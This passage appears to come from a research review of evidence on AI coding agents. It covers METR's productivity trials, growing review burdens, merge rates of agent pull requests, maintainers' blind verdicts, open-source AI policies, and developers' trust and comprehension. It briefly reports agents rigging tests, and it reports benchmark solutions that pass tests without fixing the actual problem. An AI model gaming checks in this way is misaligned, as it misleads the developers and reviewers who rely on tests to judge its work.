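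All the developers said they had to modify generated code, and 75% said they read every line. In the screen recordings, though, they spent only about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. For a task that takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, that is about 11 of the 119 minutes. Some checking may have been counted as testing or debugging, but reading generated code doesn't seem to explain the whole slowdown. Prompting, waiting and abandoned attempts also took time.

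### Objections to the trial

The trial had only 16 developers, so a few unusual people could have strongly influenced the result, and the lower end of the confidence interval is close to no effect. The trial is stronger evidence against a 20% speedup for these developers than for a slowdown of exactly 19%.

Developers who had used Cursor before, only 44% of the group, slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and the slowdown didn't shrink noticeably over each developer's first few AI tasks. This counts against some critics' suspicion that the developers were simply bad at using the tools, though Willison noted that their exposure to language models varied. Developers did seem to be faster with AI once they had used Cursor for more than 50 hours, but there were too few such tasks to be sure.

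The developers may also have done more work when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour they had expected the task to take, though this difference could be due to chance. If having AI led them to add extra tests or features, the extra time might have produced something useful. However, developers who said AI had expanded their tasks slowed down less than the others, which counts against this explanation.

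Developers may value easier work as well as faster work. After the study, 69% of the participants kept using Cursor, and one said that working with AI "felt like less effort". A developer may reasonably accept taking a little longer if the work is less tiring.

The result doesn't apply to all developers. Becker and colleagues say it is consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, where developers have less prior knowledge to give them an advantage over the tool. The study also used tools from early 2025, and current agents are far more capable.

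### Why METR couldn't repeat the experiment

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. This time AI appeared to help, although the results are also consistent with no effect. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks where they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

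METR doesn't trust these estimates. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) also reported that between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Leaving out the people and tasks that gain most from AI makes its benefit look smaller than it is.

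METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

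METR has since tried giving everyone the same task. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to make a program run faster. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI. Participants could also check the program's speed by running it, so we can't learn much from the pilot about changes that someone has to read closely.

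### Trials that found gains

The best-known early trial found a much larger effect in the opposite direction. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked 95 programmers to write a simple JavaScript web server as quickly as possible, and those with Copilot took 56% less time.

Checking took almost no time in that trial, because the programmers could see the automatic tests their server had to pass and knew at once whether they had finished. They had no existing code to compare the server with and no colleague to satisfy, and a fault that the tests missed would have no consequences for them. In terms of the formula, v was small and L was zero. Models' training data also included many simple web servers, which would have raised p.

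Becker and colleagues compare their trial with six earlier studies, all of which found gains. Three used artificial tasks, including one at Google in which developers were 21% faster. The other three looked at real work but measured how much code or how many changes people produced. In one of these, a set of field experiments, Cui and colleagues found that developers with AI completed 26% more work. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that the gain was larger for recent hires. The number of changes can rise without more getting done if people split their work into smaller pieces, and it doesn't include the time reviewers spend.

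A longer study of real work helps reconcile these results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as before. The main estimate is that each developer's own use of AI accounts for an increase of about 1.5 times. The pull requests had also become larger, so developers were not just splitting up their work.

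The gain depended heavily on the age of the code. Developers who adopted AI submitted 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, and that smaller increase could be due to chance. This is consistent with the slowdown METR found in mature projects and the large gains on small, fresh tasks. The newer repositories also used more modern languages and tools, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

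### How the bottleneck moves to reviewers

Developers spend 10% to 15% of their time on code review, according to research cited in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026). In a 40-hour week, that is four to six hours. If agents double the number of changes, reviewers must spend another four to six hours a week on review or half as long on each change.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%.

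Pull requests the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of the same size by the same developer in the same month. They received slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision. Reviewers may have had more questions about them, or developers may have used AI for changes that were harder but no larger.

For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected 38,709 articles and Reddit discussions by practitioners. They had a language model label the claims in a sample of 3,100, then worked out by hand how the claims fit together. Most accounts begin with agents producing code faster than a team can add reviewers. Reviewers then either skim or spend more of the day reviewing until they tire of it and start to skim.

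Practitioners say that generated code makes this worse because it looks polished, so reviewers check it less carefully. If nobody can explain why the code is written the way it is, the reviewer has to work out the intention behind it. A reviewer who skims also learns less about the program and is less prepared for the next change. According to these accounts, reviewers who distrust the code read it more closely. They take longer, which raises v in the formula, but they catch more faults, which lowers m.

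In the invented example of the large-project task, suppose an overloaded reviewer skims the code, spending 20 minutes on the check instead of 40, and the probability of missing a fault rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The expected time rises from 134 minutes to 157. The reviewer's queue gets shorter, but someone has to spend the extra time later dealing with the faults.

Agarwal and colleagues present their account as claims for others to test. The texts are opinions, some of them from companies that sell review tools, and language models may have written part of them. Chen and Stratton (2026) provide better evidence for the bottleneck in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, which analyses records from 718 companies. Coding agents made developers more productive at coding, but the companies' software output rose by less. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes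 needed revision. Teams that use AI also say that the volume of changes slows their reviews, according to a JetBrains report covered in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026).

It is less certain whether lighter review lets more faults through. At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss outages and code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain.

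In data from public GitHub projects that Agarwal and colleagues examined, more than half of the merged pull requests from agents had received no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the 14% typical of human pull requests. But for 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. The agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

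## What happens when generated code is offered to real projects?

Public projects merge most of the pull requests that coding agents open, but usually a smaller share than of those people write. In an early study of Claude Code, projects merged 475 of 567 agent pull requests and 516 of 567 human ones. But merge rate is a poor measure of code quality, because many developers merge their own agent's work within minutes, and many refused changes are duplicates or experiments. Maintainers who judged the code without knowing who had written it would have turned down roughly half of the solutions that passed a benchmark's tests. About one in seven written policies on AI contributions forbids generated code, and most of the others allow it with conditions.

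### The AIDev dataset

Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a GitHub dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. They identified agents' pull requests by traces such as Devin's own account, the "codex/" at the start of Codex's branch names, and the line Claude Code adds to name Claude as co-author. The current version, which Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe in *AIDev*, holds 932,791 pull requests by five agents in 116,211 repositories. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from repositories with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users use to bookmark projects they like. Only this subset includes reviews and comments.

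AIDev's data ends on August 1, 2025, so its agents are much weaker than today's. Codex alone opened 65% of the pull requests in the subset. AIDev also misses generated code that carries no trace of its origin. If a developer deletes the co-author line or pastes in code from a chat, a study that compares agents with people will probably count the code as human. For this reason, Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, calls the human label "an inference by exclusion".

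A merge in AIDev doesn't show that anyone reviewed the code. Only 39.7% of the pull requests in the subset received a review or comment from an account other than the author's, and 57.7% of the merges happened within six minutes of the pull request being opened. The records don't show how carefully the developer read the code before opening the pull request, or whether they read it at all.

### How often projects merge agents' work

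*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude Code's pull requests from early 2025 with human ones by the same developers in the same projects, which removes most differences in skill and project strictness. The projects merged 83.8% of the agent's pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones, so they refused the agent's work nearly twice as often (16% against 9%). The typical merge took about an hour for both.

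Estimates of the gap from larger samples vary, partly because some count pull requests that are still open. The table compares the first AIDev study with *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026), which excludes open pull requests.

| Author of the pull request | Merged, as a share of all (Li and colleagues, June 2025) | Merged, as a share of those closed or merged (Nakashima and colleagues) |
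|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 74.6% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 71.3% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 55.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 55.0% |
| People | 76.8% | 82.6% |

Codex's acceptance rate was well below the human rate in the earlier study and slightly above it in the later one. In the earlier study, 30% of Copilot's pull requests were still open, compared with 7% of the human ones, which partly explains Copilot's low rate. The two studies also cover different repositories and dates, which may explain some of the change.

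The table doesn't rank the agents by code quality either. Copilot opens a pull request and then does the work, so a failed attempt leaves a closed pull request behind. But a developer who runs Claude Code on their own computer can throw away a bad attempt before anyone else sees it.

Overall merge rates can even show the opposite of what happens within individual repositories, as a later and much larger study found. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, examined 349,156 pull requests, dating up to May 2026, that changed the files used to set up servers, networks and access rights. They searched the saved changes for signs of agents, which let them find generated code that developers had submitted under their own names. Projects merged 87.4% of the agent pull requests, compared with 78.9% of the human ones. Within the same repository,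 though, the merge rate for agent pull requests was 4.0 percentage points lower than for human ones.

Agents can have a higher overall merge rate than people even if every project merges human pull requests more often. In a hypothetical example, a relaxed project merges 95% of human pull requests and 91% of agents', while a strict one merges 60% and 56%. If agents send 90% of their pull requests to the relaxed project and people split theirs evenly, the overall merge rates are 87.5% for agents and 77.5% for people.

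Pull requests that openly came from an agent were 8.4 percentage points less likely to succeed than human changes of the same type in the same repository. Reviewers may hold the label against them, or developers may check code more carefully before submitting it under their own names, and these records can't separate the two explanations. Agents and people were about equal on the one kind of quality that Barrak and colleagues measured. In 2,645 matched pairs, 10.4% of agents' changes introduced a sign of wasteful or unwieldy configuration, compared with 10.3% of people's.

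*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of changes meant to make programs faster, traces the gap in merge rates between agents and people to approval. In repositories that received pull requests from both, someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' changes and 53% of people's. Projects merged about 95% of approved changes from each group. Without approval, they merged only 12% of agents' changes but 61% of people's, nearly always because the author had permission to merge them.

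These figures imply overall merge rates of about 80% for people and 41% for agents. If unapproved human changes had been merged as rarely as unapproved agent changes, the human rate would have been about 57%. More than half of the gap therefore comes from people merging their own work without approval, and that part is not evidence of whose code is better.

### Do better models get more work merged?

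Developers can freely merge their own agent's work when the agent uses their account. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examined 2,019 pull requests from the summer of 2026, most of them involving Claude Code. Developers merged 95% of their own pull requests, and 90% had no approval from anyone else.

Hua tested whether developers get more work merged with a better model. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua followed 297 of these developers before, during and after the suspension. To account for other changes over those weeks, Hua subtracted the change in merge rate among 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 throughout. Developers' merge rate was 1.4 points higher with Fable 5, but the confidence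 interval ran from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the difference could be chance. After five ordinary model upgrades, the merge rate fell by an average of 0.9 points, which could also be chance.

Hua concludes that higher benchmark scores did not lead to more finished work. The merge rate is a weak test of that claim because it was already near its maximum. In the week before an upgrade, developers who later switched models got 94.5% of their pull requests merged within seven days, and 84% of these developers got all of theirs merged. The number of merged pull requests per week has no such limit. It rose by 2.4% among developers who switched, compared with those who didn't, but the interval runs from a 4.9% fall to a 10.2% rise, so a useful gain is still possible. Developers with a better model may also give it harder tasks, which neither measure would capture.

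### The reasons for refusal

In three studies from 2026, researchers read samples of refused agent pull requests by hand. Nakashima and colleagues sampled 109 from each of the five agents and 109 from people. Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues sampled 600 for *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026). Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues inspected 717 pull requests, 353 of them refused, for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026). The table gives the agents' results, with similar categories combined.

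| Reason | Ehsani and colleagues | Nakashima and colleagues | Peralta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review, or no visible reason | 38% | 69% | 33% |
| Faulty code, including failed builds and tests | 22% | 2% | 36% |
| Duplicate, or replaced by another change | 23% | 9% | 31%, including abandoned and test-only changes |
| Unwanted change | 4% | 2% | No separate figure |
| Abandoned | Counted under "no human review" | 8% | Counted with duplicates |

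The share of rejected pull requests attributed to faulty code ranges from 2% to 36%, mainly because the researchers looked at different evidence. Nakashima and colleagues relied on what people wrote in the discussion, so they classified a change that failed its tests and drew no comment as unexplained. The other two teams also looked at the results of automatic builds and tests, and Peralta and colleagues first removed pull requests that only bots had reviewed. Their 36% is probably the best estimate of how often a rejection reflects a visible failure by the agent, at least when a person took part in the discussion. The figure was 48% for Codex and 24% for Devin.

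In Nakashima and colleagues' sample, 62% of refused human pull requests had no explanation, so silence is not a special sign of contempt for agents. Some of the other differences in refusals come from how a product works. Devin closes its own pull requests after a week without activity, so inactivity accounts for 32% of its refusals and almost none of Codex's or Copilot's.

Reviewers rarely wrote that they refused code because an AI had produced it. Nakashima and colleagues found one such case among 545 agent pull requests, and Watanabe and colleagues found one among 92. In the case Nakashima and colleagues found, the project's owner labeled the pull request "SLOP" and promised to "name and shame" others like it. These counts are a minimum, because distrust may also explain many of the refusals given without a reason.

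Agents' success also depends on the task. Ehsani and colleagues found that projects merged 84% of agents' changes to documentation, but 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their attempts to make a program faster. Reviewers may demand less of documentation because mistakes in it rarely break anything. Codex's high merge rate raises the figure for bug fixes. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) excludes Codex and reports that projects rejected 1,497 of the other four agents' 3,225 fixes, or 46%.

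### Good code that projects refuse and bad code that they merge

Suppose both of the library's volunteers notice the complaints about Sunday fees, and each tells an agent to fix them. Both fixes are correct, but the maintainer merges one pull request and closes the other, which is recorded as a failure. Agents make such duplicates more likely because starting another attempt takes almost no effort. Developers also open pull requests they never mean to merge, to trigger a project's automatic tests or try out a tool. The description of one in Nakashima and colleagues' sample included the words "Just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this".

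Merged pull requests may contain a good deal of human work. Peralta and colleagues examined 364 of them. In 7.7%, a reviewer gave feedback and the agent revised its code, and in another 7.7% the reviewer changed the code directly. These cases were concentrated in two products, one of which was Copilot. Reviewers helped with 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests, but with only one of Codex's 167.

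Watanabe and colleagues found revisions in 45.1% of Claude Code's merged pull requests, counting changes by anyone, including the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 41.5%, so most of this revision is a normal part of development. The most common revision to the agent's work was a bug fix.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) looked at 263 fixes made to agents' changes after they were merged. The agent that made the original change wrote 70% of the fixes, and people wrote 27%. These figures leave out the work of noticing the faults and sending the agent back, which somebody presumably still had to do in most cases.

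People also review agents' changes differently. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), humans working without AI tools reviewed 8% of the agent pull requests that received any review, compared with 25% of the human ones in the same repositories. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, so some of what looks like review is the reviewer directing an agent to finish the work.

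Projects seem to choose which changes to review. Agarwal and colleagues studied projects that merge some pull requests without review, and found that these projects merged 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactorings and 25% of their bug fixes that way. For human changes, the share was between 8% and 14% for every type. Skipping review of tests is riskier than it looks, because agents sometimes rig them.

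### What maintainers say when they judge the code alone

Whether a project merged a piece of code depends on the project's habits, duplicate submissions and permissions as well as the code's quality. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) avoids most of these other factors by having maintainers judge code in an experiment. METR recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the Python projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 solutions to 95 problems, generated by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Nearly all the solutions had passed the benchmark's tests.

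The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code. They reviewed it on GitHub as they normally would and either accepted it or asked for changes. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the models, since nobody had asked the models to write any.

Maintainers are sometimes harsh or inconsistent reviewers, so METR also showed them 47 human solutions that the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would score 50%.

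Even with this allowance, maintainers would have refused roughly half of the generated solutions that passed the tests. Across all the problems, including those where a model failed the tests, the models scored an average of 24 points lower when judged by maintainers than by the automatic tests. Without the allowance, the gap was 35 points.

The maintainers gave three kinds of reason. Some solutions did not fix the reported problem, although they passed the tests for it. Others fixed it but broke something else. In the mildest cases, the code worked but was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Newer Claude models produced fewer solutions that failed the tests and more whose only fault was poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved on quality too. GPT-5 was noticeably worse on quality than the Claude models. These findings fit the reasons developers give for their distrust, since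 a solution that passes every test but still needs changes is "almost right".

Comparing the models with the 68% acceptance rate for human solutions is unfair to the models, because the human solutions had already been revised in response to reviewers, whereas each model had one attempt and no feedback. METR does not claim that the models couldn't satisfy a maintainer if given the chance to revise. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human solutions, which could have made them more likely to approve that code. Even so, they turned down almost a third of the code their own projects had accepted, although they rated about 85% of the human solutions as at least 80% of the way to being ready. Requests for changes often concern a last detail on which two maintainers could disagree.

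The study used only four reviewers from three projects, and they worked without the automatic checks that normally run alongside a review. Today's models would surely do better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, but it is unclear by how much. There is only weak evidence on whether maintainers' verdicts improve as fast as test scores. METR's estimate of the difference between the two rates of improvement shrinks and loses statistical significance when only the best model of each period is counted.

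### What projects' policies allow

Many projects now have written rules on generated code. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub and found policies in 245 of them, about one in eight. They added 36 policies from well-known projects and organisations, for a total of 281.

Of the policies counted, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Permission nearly always comes with conditions. Two-thirds of the policies require a person to review, understand or test the code, 49% require contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 43% state that the human contributor is accountable for the result. Projects that mention messages and bug reports are stricter about them than about code. An earlier count of 118 policies by the same researchers found 78% permissive, so there is no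 sign of a general move towards bans.

Projects change their AI policies quickly, so any account of one project's policy may soon be out of date. In 2026, projects created 84 of the 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, and they have already revised half of the 92.

Projects restrict generated code on several grounds, and better models would weaken some of them more than others:

- **Reviewer time.** Maintainers, many of them volunteers, can't read everything that agents can produce. The team behind the compiler for the programming language Rust has moved to let reviewers reject burdensome pull requests outright, according to Hora and colleagues. This rule concerns the burden, and a project can apply it without finding out who or what wrote the code.
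- **Correctness.** Code that looks right and isn't may get past a tired reviewer. This ground weakens as models improve, and it matters most where a fault could do serious harm.
- **Copyright.** A model may reproduce code from its training data whose licence the project can't accept. Many projects ask contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their work, and someone who doesn't know where the code came from may be unable to do so honestly. QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, began declining generated code in June 2025 for this reason. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, had banned it in April 2024, citing copyright along with quality and ethics. Even flawless code wouldn't remove the objection.
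- **Accountability.** When a change breaks something a year later, the project needs a person who can explain it. A contributor who never understood the code can't help, however well it worked at first.
- **Training newcomers.** A maintainer may spend an hour explaining a mistake to a beginner because that person might later share the work. If the beginner only pastes the explanation into an agent, the project gets a corrected change but no new maintainer.

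### Cheap to submit, expensive to review

Before agents, a stranger who wanted to change a large project usually had to spend hours learning enough of its code to write something plausible. That effort limited how many changes people sent and gave the maintainer some reason to think the sender cared about the result. An agent removes most of the effort. Li and colleagues mention one developer who submitted 164 pull requests in three days with an agent, after submitting 176 in the previous three years without one.

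Reviewing code has not sped up as much as generating it. In the invented example from the discussion of checking time, a large-project task takes 5 minutes to prompt an agent to do, 40 minutes to check, and 90 minutes for the maintainer to write by hand. If strangers send ten generated changes and one is useful, the maintainer spends 400 minutes on review and saves 90. The senders spend 50 minutes between them, and one gets credit for a contribution. The project breaks even only if at least 44% of the changes (40/90) are useful, but a sender may accept a much lower chance of success.

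The maintainer could also have run the agent, so a stranger's prompt saves the project only about five minutes. The project lacks the 40 minutes needed to check the result. A contributor who checks the change well and can answer questions about it saves the maintainer that work. On this view, the many policies that demand human involvement make sense, because they require contributors to do the work that maintainers lack time for.

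Projects also try to spend less time on each bad submission. Of the 188 countermeasures that Hora and colleagues recorded, 48% were some form of closing pull requests aggressively, 21% were bans on users and 14% were bans on fully autonomous agents. In the example, if the maintainer can dismiss eight of the nine useless changes after two minutes each, the total falls from 400 minutes to 96, and the project almost breaks even. Quick dismissals will sometimes reject good code, and they add to the number of refusals with no stated reason.

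*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for generated code than for human code. That difference in effort per change is much smaller than the complaints suggest, and the larger problem seems to be the volume of generated changes.

In the mid-2025 data, most agent pull requests came from people who already had a connection to the project. Russo identified who had started the agent for 80% of the agent pull requests in 317 repositories. Owners and members of the project started 43.8% of all agent pull requests, other collaborators and past contributors 32.1%, and outsiders 3.7%. Outsiders opened a slightly larger share of the human pull requests, 4.8%. A few famous projects may well receive far more agent pull requests from outsiders than these averages suggest. Russo also found that refusal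 rates varied considerably more between repositories for agents' pull requests than for people's.

### The case against bans

A ban relies on contributors to be honest, because reviewers often can't tell whether a model wrote the code. Barrak and colleagues found traces of an agent in 12.3% of the infrastructure changes that appeared to come from people, and that count misses developers who removed the traces. Openly generated changes already do worse than undisclosed ones, which gives contributors a reason to keep quiet, and a ban strengthens that reason. It keeps away careful contributors who would have disclosed the tool and explained how they tested the code. Careless contributors remove the co-author line and submit anyway, so the reviewer loses a useful warning.

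Bans also turn away work that projects would have wanted. Maintainers accept most of what agents submit, and they reject some of the rest because it duplicates other work, not because the code is bad. A project short of reviewers could limit how many pull requests a newcomer may have open, or close any whose author can't explain the change. Such rules address the shortage directly, would also catch careless human work, and would remain useful if the models improve.

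Supporters of bans can answer that a simple rule saves time, because a maintainer who may close a pull request for being generated doesn't have to read it or argue with its author about quality. Imperfect enforcement isn't a decisive objection, since projects also keep rules against copying other people's code that they can't fully enforce. But a ban saves time only if contributors obey it or reviewers recognise generated code quickly, and both become less likely as agents write code that looks more like a colleague's. The copyright argument for a ban holds up better because it doesn't depend on saving time. A project that can't accept code of unknown origin has the same reason to refuse it whether the code is good or bad.

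## Do developers distrust generated code too much or too little?

Many developers who say they distrust generated code still use it without checking it thoroughly. In a survey from November 2026, 25% of 116 developers said they read every line before running it, and all but one had accepted generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Experiments on security and code comprehension suggest that developers often distrust generated code too little. There is less evidence that they distrust it too much, although some of their distrust is probably unnecessary for small tasks whose results are easy to check.

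### What developers say and what they do

In Sonar's October 2025 survey, 96% of respondents did not fully trust generated code to be correct, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it. These answers can be consistent, because a developer may reasonably skip the check on a script that will run once.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) asked 116 developers in Bangladesh how they check generated code. A quarter said they thoroughly read every line before running it. Another 44.8% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it straight away. The most common check was to run the code and look at the output (73.3%). Only 26.7% used unit tests, which each check one small part of a program.

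Almost all the developers (99.1%) had accepted a subtle bug at least once, but this could happen even if such bugs were rare. Suppose a developer accepts 20 pieces of generated code a day for 200 working days, and one piece in 1,000 contains a subtle bug. The chance of never accepting a bug is 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%, so nearly every developer would have accepted one even though 99.9% of the code had no subtle bug. Developers might well give a similar answer if asked the same question about their colleagues' code.

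Developers who read generated code more carefully tended to report accepting buggy code less often. Latif and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (the two rankings are exactly reversed) through 0 (no overall tendency either way) to 1 (the rankings match). Careful reading had a correlation of −0.53 with how often people had accepted buggy code, and −0.68 with accepting code because it "looks right".

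These are strong correlations for a survey, but they don't establish that reading prevents bugs. Experience may explain part of the pattern. About half of the developers with at least eight years of experience read every line, compared with about one in nine of the others. Experienced developers may also give their tools clearer instructions. But the correlation between experience and careful reading was only 0.27, too weak to produce the −0.53 correlation by itself. Self-reporting is a bigger problem, because the same people reported both their reading and their bugs. Someone who wants to seem careful may exaggerate the reading and forget some of the bugs.

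The true effect of reading could also be larger than the correlation suggests. Developers may read more carefully after a bad bug, so some of the most careful readers may have a long history of bugs.

Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers build a small web application. One of them doubted some generated code but accepted it anyway, because it had already cost money to generate and rejecting it would waste that money. Another stopped the agent when its reasoning went wrong, but later couldn't find a small bug in the finished code. Both developers were suspicious of the agent, but their suspicion did little to protect their programs.

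### Why developers let faulty code through

Generated code usually looks tidy and comes with a confident explanation. One of Latif and colleagues' respondents wrote that "the confident tone did the reviewing for me". This developer had merged a change after only skimming it, because the model's explanation listed unusual cases as handled.

People also check less effectively when the code is complex. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh, Sovrano and colleagues asked 385 participants to review a code change and accept or reject a proposed revision to it. The revision was either right or wrong, and the code was either simple or complex. Reviewers accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Calibrated reviewers would have asked for more evidence when the code was harder to judge. Tired reviewers with long queues probably have the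 same problem, though the experiment did not test this.

Developers can't rely on their own sense of how well the work is going. Developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

Security experiments show a similar overconfidence. The best-known one is dated, because it used a model from 2022. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. The study had 47 participants and five tasks, according to *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, and those who trusted the AI less wrote more secure code. This is direct evidence that distrust is useful, but the sceptics may simply have known more about security.

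*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with 44 professional developers. Each did one task with GitHub Copilot, which then used GPT-4o, and another without AI. One task was to connect a program to a server securely, and the other was to let a program count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission. The researchers told the developers in advance that security would be assessed.

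Copilot helped the developers write code that worked, but didn't make it significantly more secure. Only two developers mentioned security in their prompts, and many did not realise their finished code was insecure. The developers who worked without Copilot did no better on security, so this experiment doesn't support trusting hand-written code more. It does show that developers can be too confident even when they know someone will check for security flaws. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might well write safer code without being asked.

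Experience may not protect developers from accepting insecure code. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers watched 15 professional engineers do security-related tasks with AI assistants, and experience did not reliably predict how secure the results were. The sample is small, but the finding is a caution against relying on careful reading alone. The experienced developers in Latif and colleagues' survey read generated code much more carefully, but even careful readers can miss flaws they don't know how to recognise.

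### Do developers understand the code they generate?

Developers who didn't write their code may not understand it well enough to judge it. Cognitive debt is the gap between what a program does and what its team understands about it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) applies the term to teams that adopt generated code without fully understanding it.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured this gap for individuals. Its 35 participants, who included students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short Java program by hand and another with a chat model. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers then planted faults in both programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them. The participants didn't know beforehand that they would be asked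 to do this, so they had no reason to study the code unusually closely.

| | Code written by hand | Code written with the model | Code never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write the program | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | None |
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time spent looking for faults | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

Using the model saved about ten minutes of writing and added only 30 seconds to the search for faults, so it was much quicker overall for programs this small. But participants missed 20% of the faults in the code they had generated, compared with 11.5% in the code they had written. Ten participants admitted checking their generated code only superficially, including one who said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

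Participants still understood their generated code much better than code they had never seen, though the comparison is approximate because the unseen code had five planted faults instead of four. A maintainer reviewing a colleague's change also starts with unfamiliar code, so generated code looks worse when compared with code you wrote yourself than with someone else's.

The loss may be larger with agents, which leave the developer with less to write. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a simple browser game. Some used an agent based on GPT-4.1 that edited their code. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users built the game more accurately but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When they had to add features without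 the agent, they did little better than the chatbot's users, despite starting with better code. They still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without help from GPT-4o. Those with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz and weren't significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill developers most need for checking generated code. The developers without AI had run into more errors during the task and had to fix them on their own.

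Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how developers used the model. The four who let it write everything averaged 39%, while two who generated the code and then asked questions about it averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because the developers chose their own approach, the difference may reflect how curious they already were.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, 2026) found a similar trade-off among 55 students. Those with ChatGPT scored 89% on programming tasks, compared with 69% for those without it. When asked to recall what they had done, the ChatGPT users scored 41% and the others scored 53%. Both groups forgot similar amounts over the next 48 hours, so the ChatGPT users seem to have taken in less to begin with.

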